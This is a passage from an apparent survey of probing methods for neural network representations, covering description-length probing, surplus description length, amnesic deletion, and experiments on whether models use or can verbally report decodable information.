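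This formula does not count the bits needed to send the probe, so Alice could cheat by training a large MLP until it had memorized every label, which would bring L almost to zero. But Bob does not have that MLP, and sending him its weights would amount to sending the labels. Uncompressed, the weights would also take far more bits than the labels themselves. The MLP in Voita and Titov's main experiment has about two million weights, which at 32 bits each would take more than 60 million bits, while the 950,028 tags it is supposed to compress take only about five million bits without any probe.

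### Two ways to pay for the probe

Few of those weights need 32 bits of precision. In the variational code, Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the probe's weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that have to be exact and wide for weights that hardly matter. The codelength is

L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) − E_w∼β [Σ log₂ p_w(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

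where p_w is the probe with weights w. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from α, is the price of the probe. The second is the cost of the labels, as before, averaged over weights drawn from β.

Suppose a weight has a uniform prior between −8 and 8. If training narrows it to an interval of width 1, the divergence is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. For an interval of width 1/64, it is 10 bits. A weight that stays as uncertain as it was under the prior adds no bits, and the probe can do without it. Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only if that saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the divergence. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours switching off whole units, so training also prunes the probe.

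The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure, and they divide the labels into blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. Both of them train a probe on it, and because they follow the same steps from the same starting point, they end up with identical weights. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, both train again on everything sent so far, and so on. The codelength is

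L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ pⱼ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pⱼ is the probe trained on the first j blocks, and the inner sum runs over the labels in block j + 1. Every label is new to the probe that encodes it, so memorizing old labels helps only if they say something about later ones.

Suppose Alice has 16 binary labels to send, in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. The table compares hidden states from which a probe learns the property quickly with ones from which it learns slowly. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

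| Block | Labels | Quick: probability | Quick: bits | Slow: probability | Slow: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Total | 16 | | 5.9 | | 13.9 |

Without any learning, the message would take 16 bits. Given a few thousand more labels, the slow probe might become as accurate as the quick one, and a researcher who compared only their final accuracies would see no difference. The slow probe's online code would still be longer, because the code's length includes the losses from while the probe was learning.

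The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov calculate one by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the labels from the total code length. In the quick case, if that probe gives each of the 16 labels a probability of 0.95, encoding the labels takes 1.2 bits, and the other 4.7 bits are due to the probe having to learn to predict them.

For either code, mutual information limits how many bits the hidden states can save on average compared with a code that uses only the labels' frequencies. The saving will come close to this limit only if a probe can learn to extract the information without adding many bits to the code.

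### Codelengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the online code, they trained the MLP on 0.1 percent of the data, then 0.2 percent, roughly doubling the amount each time. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on the rest of the sentence. Each cell gives the result for the real tags followed by the result for the control task, with codelengths in kilobits.

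| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This has a simple explanation: the word vector is enough to determine the random tag, but the real tag of "run" also depends on the sentence. Going by accuracy, one would have to conclude that the word vectors encode the random tags better. The codelengths avoid this conclusion, because the probe has to learn the random tags word by word and the online code for them is 1.7 times as long. (Voita and Titov describe the control codes as at least twice as long as the real ones, which is true only of the upper layers, where they are five to six times as long.)

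Pruning shows that the probe needs more weights to learn random tags than real ones. The variational probe for layer 1 started with 1,024 inputs and 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For the real tags, training kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. For the random tags, it kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights compared with 40,000 for the real tags. Hewitt and Liang had to try one size after another to find small probes, whereas variational training determines the size itself. Voita and Titov conclude that needing few labels and needing few weights both indicate a strong regularity in the hidden states.

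They also tried ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten, but the code for the random tags was longer in all ten. The real tags always had their shortest code at layer 1 and their longest at layer 0. When the layers were ranked by accuracy, changing the random seed could change their order. Accuracy was 97.48 percent at layer 1 and 97.31 percent at layer 2 with one seed, but 97.38 and 97.48 percent with another.

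The claim that codelength is stable holds for the order of the layers and for the real tags, whose online code at layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. It fails for the control task, whose code at the same layer varied from 477 to 790 kilobits. A researcher who measured selectivity by the gap between the two codes would therefore still have to account for the size of the probe. The experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe would give the same order, because all ten probes were MLPs.

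Codelength doesn't settle the earlier dispute over ELMo's layers either. Layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags, but layer 2 has the larger gap between real and random tags, at 602 kilobits compared with 419. Layer 1 also has the shorter code for random tags, which supports Hewitt and Liang's view that words are easier to recognize from it. But this can't fully explain its short code for real tags, because words are easiest to recognize from layer 0, which has the longest code for real tags.

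### Trained and random encoders

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a random encoder that, like Hewitt and Liang's, kept the trained word vectors. They used seven tasks in which the probe sees only the hidden states of one or two marked stretches of a sentence. The table gives accuracies for layer 1 and online codelengths in kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random (%) | Word vectors only | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
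|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 91.9 / 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

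The trained layer has the shorter code on every task. For parts of speech, a two-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a code about a third shorter. But on coreference, the variational code for layer 2 was longer with trained weights (56.8 kilobits) than with random ones (54.3 kilobits).

Voita and Titov write that context helps the random network less than half as much as it helps the trained one. This is true if help is measured by how many times shorter the code is than a code without any probe. For parts of speech, the code is 24.5 times shorter with word vectors alone, 38.5 times with the random layer and 58.8 times with the trained layer. The gap is smaller when measured in bits. The random layer saves 168 kilobits over the word vectors and the trained layer saves 270, so the random layer achieves 62 percent of the trained layer's saving. That share is 68 percent for grammatical relations,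 but only about a tenth for semantic roles and types of phrase. Random layers still mix information from neighbouring words into each hidden state, which evidently shortens the code a lot for some properties.

### What else changes the codelength

A codelength depends on the code as well as on the hidden states and labels, and some choices in designing the code have nothing to do with the network. For the variational code, the main choice is the prior. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, compressed pictures of handwritten digits with a generative model whose weights had a normal prior, and varied the prior's standard deviation. They got good compression only in a small range around 0.1, and the codes were shortest when they left out the prior's contribution altogether. Their model was not a probe, and they point out that the prior matters less as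 the dataset grows. Still, Voita and Titov report results for only one kind of prior, so their results cannot show how much a different prior would change the codelengths.

The online code replaces the prior with a training procedure, so its length depends on that procedure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain that with a high learning rate, a model may predict badly at first and very well later, while a low rate may give a shorter code but a worse final model. The order of the examples also affects the length, though shuffling them and averaging over several orders reduces the problem. Donoway and colleagues call the dependence on the algorithm "not a defect but a feature", since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to study training,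 but someone who wants to know what a network has learned would prefer a number that didn't change with the probe's learning rate.

*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* makes the description length depend less on the choice of a single probe. Its code combines the predictions of several kinds of probe and can switch between them as the labels arrive. If a linear probe predicts best after a hundred labels and an MLP after a hundred thousand, the code can switch from one to the other. Researchers still choose which probes to include, but one poor choice affects the result less.

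Dataset size is harder to deal with, because it can reverse the ranking of two representations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song et al., 2020) plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. Accuracy on a fixed dataset corresponds to one point on this curve. Mutual information corresponds to the point the curve approaches with unlimited labels and an ideal probe, and the online codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. When the curves for two representations cross, which one ranks higher can depend on the size of the dataset.

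Their example uses a secret list of positions in a string of d bits. The label is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones at those positions and 0 otherwise. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is wrong a fixed share of the time, and the other is the string itself. The noisy copy is useful immediately, but more examples never lower the learner's error rate. The string is useless until the learner has seen d linearly independent examples. The learner can then find the secret positions by solving a set of linear equations, and it makes no mistakes after that.

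For example, if the string is 100 bits long and the noisy copy is wrong 10 percent of the time, encoding the labels takes 0.47 bits per label with the noisy copy, however many labels there are, and about 100 bits in total with the string. The noisy copy gives the shorter code until there are a little over 200 labels. Its code is 47 bits long after 100 labels and 469 bits long after 1,000.

The string gives the shorter description length in the long run. This is a problem for measuring what a network knows, because a network that merely copied its input would do just as well. The result also assumes a learner that solves linear equations. An MLP trained in the usual way would need far more examples, because this kind of rule is known to be hard for MLPs to learn.

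The same reversal occurs with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues used the part-of-speech task and the code that Voita and Titov had released. With 461 labels, the word vectors had the shortest codelength, at 885, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 labels, they had the longest, at 92,403, compared with 52,649 for layer 1 and 65,469 for layer 2. The order of the layers was stable across ten probes and five seeds in the original experiments, but these all used the same large dataset.

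### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the predictions instead of the number of labels. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved. The surplus description length is the total loss above that tolerance:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i labels, and the sum has no upper limit. Once the loss falls below ε and stays there, further labels add nothing. In the 16-label example with a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the quick probe has a surplus of 4.5 bits, which would stay the same with a million more labels. The slow probe has used up 12.3 bits without reaching the tolerance, so all we know is that its surplus is at least that large.

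On ELMo, with a tolerance of 0.1, the surplus is 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. The word vectors did not reach the tolerance with the data available, so 40,883 is only a lower bound on their surplus. With 461 labels, every layer's result is a lower bound. This is an improvement on the ordinary codelength, which gave as definite a ranking of the layers from that little data as it did from a thousand times more.

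The choice of tolerance can still decide which representation scores better. In the example with the secret positions, a tolerance of 0.5 bits gives the noisy copy a surplus of zero and the string a surplus of about 50 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the string has a surplus of about 90 bits and the noisy copy never reaches the tolerance. At least the researcher has to state what counts as solving the task, whereas with an ordinary codelength the size of the dataset determines this by default. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance. They also concede that their measure, like the ordinary codelength, depends on the probe and its training.

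### Later uses

Researchers have since applied description length to questions well outside grammar. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, covers both codes but deals with explanations of a model's answers rather than hidden states. One chapter reprints *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, in which Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned. One passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model may answer from the passage or from memory, and a highlight explanation is supposed to show which by scoring how much each word of the input contributed to the answer.

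To test such explanations, Sun and colleagues ask how well the highest scores in the passage predict which source the model used. In the coding game, Bob has the scores and Alice has to tell him "passage" or "memory" for each question. They measure this with both mutual information and description length, because mutual information ignores how complicated the relation between scores and labels is. Overall, the best explanations came from a method based on the attention heads that matter most for using the passage, and every method became less accurate as the passages grew longer. The labels come from the model's own answers, so nobody had to annotate them, which is unusual for a probing method.

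*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to the hidden states of Chronos, a model for time series. Instead of retraining a probe for every block, it continuously updates a single one, mixing older examples in with the new ones. It also uses control tasks, on the expectation that with a selective probe the code for the control labels will be about as long as it would be without a probe. The ELMo probes would fail this test badly. Because words recur, the code for the random tags at layer 0 is 17 times shorter than a code without a probe. The expectation is reasonable only when random labels do not recur with recognizable inputs.

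Researchers who try to remove information from a representation want the code to be long. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained networks based on BERT to classify texts while removing information about gender, race or age from the hidden states. They then trained new probes to recover those attributes and reported codelength as well as accuracy. On their eight datasets, the codes for the protected attributes were significantly longer than after ordinary training. A longer code shows that the attribute has become harder for this kind of probe to learn, but it doesn't show that the attribute is gone. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which contains full information about the enemy's plan even though no one can read it. Similarly, an attribute that needs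 many bits with an MLP probe might need very few with another probe or with the layers that follow.

Donoway and colleagues use the online code to ask whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability it already had or teaches it a new one. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the tuned model is not a probe in the sense used here, but the problem closely resembles that of the strong probe. Their measure is the excess description length:

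EDL = L_online − n · L_test

where n is the number of training examples and L_test is the average loss of the final model on new ones. If the final probes in the 16-label example do as well on new data as on the last block, the excess is 4.7 bits for the quick case and 2.1 bits for the slow one. The slow probe has the smaller excess because it has learned less so far. A small excess therefore doesn't by itself mean that an ability was already there, and one has to look at how the final model performs as well.

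According to Donoway and colleagues, the two kinds of learning differ in how the excess grows. If the model already has the ability, a few examples may be enough to indicate which of its abilities is wanted. If the ability combines many separate pieces, the examples have to cover them all. With 50 pieces that occur at random, this takes about 225 examples on average, and the excess per example should rise as the model approaches full coverage and then fall. These predictions come from simplified models of learning, but Donoway and colleagues report that a companion paper confirms them in experiments.

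In another of their simplified models, a rule saves one bit on each input it applies to but applies to only one input in a thousand, so learning it improves the expected loss by only a thousandth of a bit per example. A codelength for a broad property such as truth would therefore barely depend on whether a network knew about rare topics. Researchers interested in those topics would have to compute a separate codelength for them.

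### Pricing capacity instead of forbidding it

Description length makes it easier to choose between a weak probe that misses information and a strong one that computes the answer itself. Researchers can start with a large probe family because the code grows mainly with the capacity the probe needs. In the earlier example of two units and their product, an MLP can compute the product with a modestly longer code, and the code will be shorter if the network already supplies the product. Pareto probing leaves the trade-off between accuracy and complexity open, whereas description length fixes it by counting a bit used to describe the probe as equal to a bit saved on the labels.

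This exchange rate favours strong probes when labels are plentiful, because Alice uses bits on the probe once and saves bits on every label. Consider again the network that only copies the digits of a number. Suppose that learning trial division adds 10,000 bits to the probe, and that sending the factors without it takes 10 bits per number. With 1,000 numbers, the probe saves only about as many bits as it adds. With a million, it adds a hundredth of a bit per number, hardly more than a probe on a network that had done the factoring. The codelength per label is then no better than accuracy at telling the two networks apart. The number of bits used on the probe still differs by 10,000 between the networks, as would the surplus description length, which suggests reporting the probe's bits separately.

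The code length also excludes anything that Alice and Bob share at the start. This makes little difference for an MLP with random starting weights, but a verbalizer may already know the answers, so its code may be short even if the network under study did not know them. A fairer measure would be the difference between this code length and the length the same verbalizer achieves when given the input text instead of the hidden states.

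Voita and Titov give no codelength below which a network counts as knowing a property, and there is no obvious way to derive one. Encoding the real tags from layer 1 of ELMo takes about a tenth of a bit per word, far less than encoding the random tags, but the theory doesn't imply that a tenth of a bit is knowledge and half a bit is not. A natural minimum would be a shorter code than a random encoder's, which ELMo's second layer would fail to give for coreference under the variational code. To require more than that, researchers would have to choose a margin in bits, much as the test in the first section required a margin in percentage points.

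Codelength also depends on how easily a probe can learn the labels as given, including the wrong ones. If a probe gives the true answer a probability of 0.95, a correct binary label takes 0.07 bits to encode and an incorrect one takes 4.3. A network that represents a property more accurately than the annotators do can therefore have a longer code than one that reproduces their mistakes. In cases like Christiano's, where nobody has the true labels, their codelength can't be computed.

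## Information that can be decoded but is not used or reported

High probe accuracy or a short codelength shows how easily a probe can read a property from a hidden state, but not what the model does with it. A property is decodable if a probe in a stated family can predict it from the state. The model uses the property in a task if its output on that task depends on the state's information about the property. The model can report the property if it answers correctly when asked about it. Researchers have found decodable properties that were useless to the network. They have also found a model that answered at chance about something a linear probe read almost perfectly, and a model that relied on information that was not, at that moment, in a form it could put into words.

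### Properties that training did not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. Tense was useless for this task because it never varied. For comparison, they trained identical networks on random samples of the same size from all the pairs. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

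They then trained MLP probes with 200 hidden units on the data that Conneau and colleagues had built, where guessing is right half the time. These are the accuracies for one of the four kinds of network, a recurrent one that averages its states over the sentence:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
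| Number of object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four kinds, making a property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The rule used to sort sentences by tense agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 89 percent of the time, but a few missorted present-tense sentences can hardly explain such similar results.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and used the full training set, accuracy for the averaging network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent on tense, but only from 76.5 to 67.7 percent on subject number and from 72.3 to 63.9 percent on object number. Even with random vectors, whether tense varied in the training data made almost no difference.

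A network can also encode a property that is pure noise, as Ravichander and colleagues showed with an artificial task. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the right answer was "entailed" if both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in a random half of the strings. Although c was irrelevant to the answer, probes detected its presence well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but probes recovered less about c from their hidden states. Training rewards right answers, so it doesn't force a network with spare room in its hidden state to discard irrelevant information.

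### Deleting a property and measuring the output

If a model uses a property, taking the property out of its hidden states should change what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, using a deletion method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Collect hidden states from one layer, with a label for each, such as the word's part of speech.
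2. Train a linear probe to predict the labels.
3. Remove from every state the directions the probe reads. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with h′ = h − (w · h)w, after which the weighted sum w · h′ is zero for every input. A probe with 45 output classes has 45 lists of weights, so this step removes up to 45 directions.
4. Train a new probe on the altered states, because other directions may still carry the property, and remove what it reads as well.
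5. Stop when a new probe does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common label.
6. Pass the altered states to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

Deleting directions can make BERT's predictions worse whatever information they hold, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly.

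| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
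| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe on BERT's representations is 85 percent accurate at identifying whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. Yet BERT predicts words slightly better when this information is deleted. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. They also report almost no correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how much deleting that property harms word prediction, although six properties are too few to establish much about a correlation.

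Deleting part-of-speech information clearly did harm, and the pattern of harm fits what was deleted. In a further experiment, where BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, the deletion cut BERT's accuracy from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. Elazar and colleagues found that "and" had turned into "rotate" in one sentence and "of" into "say" in another.

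The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's states have 768 components, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. With hidden words, BERT's accuracy was 4.67 percent after either kind of removal. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, a property shows no sign of use if random removal does as much harm, so they have no evidence in that setting that BERT uses grammatical relations.

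As a second control, they gave the deleted labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its final step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97 percent, which suggests that the deletion had removed little else that mattered. But retraining alone raised the undamaged model's accuracy by three to four points, so a return to 94 percent would not quite be a full recovery.

### Training the probe again after the deletion

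In a faster test, researchers train one probe and delete its direction without repeating the process. They read a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needed the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it did not. Jiang, whose bracket-counting networks appeared above, argues that neither conclusion follows unless the deletion has removed the property, and that it usually has not. Training a second probe on the altered states is enough to check whether the property is gone.

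Jiang ran this check on 60 small networks of five designs, each with states of 128 numbers. Each network had learned to track bracket depth, combine permutations, or track parity, which is whether a string has so far contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

Jiang explains this with a hidden state that holds a label y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first copy, deleting that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads the second. An ordinary probe that penalizes large weights would split its weight between the copies, however, and deleting its direction would remove both. A slightly different example avoids this difficulty. Let y be +1 or −1, let n be some unrelated quantity between −0.4 and 0.4, and let the state be (y + n, n). The only weighted sum that equals y exactly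 is the first component minus the second. Deleting that direction leaves

h′ = (y/2 + n, y/2 + n)

and both components still have the same sign as y, so a new probe makes no mistakes. The original probe used the second component to cancel n, so its direction was not the only one along which the states for +1 and −1 differed.

In Jiang's experiments on parity and permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9 percent of the networks' accuracy above chance. (An appendix gives drops of 19 and 32 percent for single directions in two designs trained on parity, and Jiang does not explain the difference.) Jiang then repeated the deletion until probes failed or 100 directions were gone. This removed 78 to 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network design, while random deletions of the same size removed at most 3.9 percent. A researcher who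 looked only at the small drops from single deletions would have wrongly concluded that these networks did not use the information the probe read.

The effects of repeated deletion can also be hard to interpret. In the LSTM networks trained on parity, a new probe was still right 86 percent of the time after 100 deletions, but the networks had lost 97 percent of their accuracy above chance. Parity was still in the state, so its absence cannot explain the failure. The deletions must have disturbed the form in which later layers read parity, or something else those layers needed. In one network, by contrast, no linear probe could find parity in the tested layer after 23 deletions, but the network still did its task perfectly well.

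The layer where a probe decodes a property most accurately may not be the layer where deleting that property does the most harm. Jiang retrained Pythia-160M, a twelve-layer language model, to track brackets. The probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting a single direction did the most harm four layers earlier. Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch when BERT predicted masked words. Deleting part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode it accurately only toward the end of the network.

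Both procedures stop when linear probes fail, so the property may still be encoded non-linearly. A stricter rule would continue until MLP probes failed too, but a strong enough probe can compute the property from any state that preserves the input. Researchers would have to delete part of the input itself to make every possible probe fail, and the model might then fail because it lacks that input rather than because it lacks the property. A deletion experiment therefore depends on the choice of probe family, just as the original probe does.

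### What a model can report

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report that linear probes recovered the bracket depth 82 percent of the time from the internal states of Gemma, a Google model with nine billion parameters. When Gemma worked through the same kind of bracket problem in writing, it got none right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model held the correct state but lacked a way to turn it into an answer. However, the probes read the states at the end of each written reasoning step, and these steps evidently mention the depth, since another experiment in the paper corrupts them by inserting wrong depths. The probes may therefore have been reading a number that had just appeared in the text.

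A cleaner comparison comes from research on introspection, which in this setting means a model's ability to report on its own internal activity. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B, a language model with published weights from every stage of its training, a list of nine short numbered sentences. While the model read the list, they added the same vector to the hidden states at every word of one sentence:

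h ← h + α · r · v

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and α sets the strength. The prompt then asked which sentence had been altered. The words were the same whichever sentence they chose, so the text gave no clue. On the same trials, a linear probe tried to name the sentence from the state at the last word of the prompt.

With the vector added at the first layer at strength 4, the accuracies changed as follows. Chance accuracy was 11.1 percent.

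| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The top row is a clear case of information that a probe can decode but the model cannot report. What this shows about introspection is less clear, because a language model this early in training can hardly answer any questions, and the probe had 288 labelled examples while the model had none. Asking the model a question of the same form about the visible text, such as which sentence mentions a cat, would show whether it could follow the task.

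In a more informative test on the released model, Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6, at the same relative strength. The probe was right 83.1 percent of the time and the model 37.7 percent. The same model had answered correctly on nine trials in ten when they added the vector at the first layer, so it could follow the question, but what it could report depended on where the vector was added.

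Some of the probe's success also does not depend on training. When the model's weights were still random, the probe identified the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In other untrained networks with the same architecture, Rubin and colleagues left out the question and put up to 256 further tokens after the list, and probes still performed above chance. Attention carries the disturbance forward even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model that passes this test may only be reporting a surface-level trace, and need not have broader access to its own computations. Their comparison also does not establish that the model's correct answers depend on the features the probe found.

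Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify the part of a hidden state that a model can put into words. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the hidden state at one token would change the last layer's state at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over positions in a thousand texts:

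J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce. Each token thus has its own direction in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a couple of dozen of these directions are strongly active at once, and that together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the states.

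The researchers then split the vector for a concept, such as a sport, into the part made of these directions and the remainder. The first part held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category and name it, and before it answered they swapped one part of the item's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. A linear probe could presumably read the concept from the remainder, even though that part has almost no effect on what the model reports.

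The clearest example of a model using information separately from reporting it concerns the width of a line of text. To continue a passage with fixed line breaks, Claude has to track how many characters the line contains. It broke lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no number words while it did so. When the researchers swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks did not move. When they asked how long the line was, number words appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. The same swap changed that answer to 65.

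Claude was therefore using the count before it held the count in a form it could put into words, and it produced that form when a question required it. A model can also hold information in such a form without using it for the current task. While Claude continued a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was active in the lens, but replacing it with "French" did not stop Claude from writing Spanish. The replacement did change Claude's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in.

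The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, so an inactive lens does not prove that a model has nothing to report. The researchers also built the lens from effects on the model's output, so its connection with verbal report is partly a result of how it was built. The experiments in which the model had to reason through an unspoken step are stronger evidence. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answered 8. After the researchers replaced its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered 6, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

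### When a state represents something

Philosophers have tried to say what, beyond decodability, makes a hidden state a representation of a property. Harding (2023) proposes three criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*: the state must carry information about the property, the rest of the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. The third criterion is meant to exclude signals like smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it.

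Each criterion suggests an experiment. A probe tests for information and a deletion tests for use. Harding adds that a deletion should target the information in the form that later layers decode and leave the rest of the state unchanged. The parity networks that failed while parity was still decodable show how difficult this is. To test for misrepresentation, researchers can edit a state so that later layers treat the input as having a different value of the property. For example, if a model reads a singular subject and an edit makes it write a plural verb, the edited state has misrepresented the subject. The Othello network appears to meet all three criteria, since probes decoded the board from its states and edits to those states changed its moves to match. Tense meets the first criterion in Ravichander and colleagues' control networks, since probes could decode it, but it could not help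 those networks with their task.

Under Harding's criteria, a state may represent a property for one task but not for another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, and so weaker as explanations. If BERT represents part of speech only for guessing hidden words, the claim explains little about BERT's other behaviour. The line-width experiment supports Harding's view, because the same exchange of directions changed the model's answer in one task and had no effect in another. But Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged one concept for another across sixteen different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. At double strength, the exchange produced the matching answer in 101 of 192 trials. When one state serves many tasks in this way, researchers can support a general claim about what it represents.

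Neuroscientists had the same dispute about brain scans. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity to predict what a person is seeing, and many have inferred that the patterns represent whatever the classifier can predict. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein call this inference the decoder's dictum and reject it in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). A classifier may use information in the recordings that the brain does not use, and making the classifier linear does not rule this out. They recommend connecting what a classifier decodes to behaviour. For example, people should be quicker to categorize an image if its activity pattern lies far from the classifier's boundary between two categories.

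In one respect, it is harder to tell whether decoded information is used in a brain than in a neural network. A scanner measures blood flow averaged over many neurons, a signal that other parts of the brain do not receive. By contrast, a probe on a network's hidden state receives the same numbers as the next layer. Researchers can also edit those numbers and rerun the network, which they can rarely do with a brain. This makes causal tests practical, but researchers still need a way to locate the property in the hidden state.

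### Flexible maps in causal tests

The most ambitious causal tests check whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and look for an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a hidden state into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs, convert both hidden states, copy the numbers for one variable from the second state into the first, convert the result back and let the network finish. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these exchanges after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

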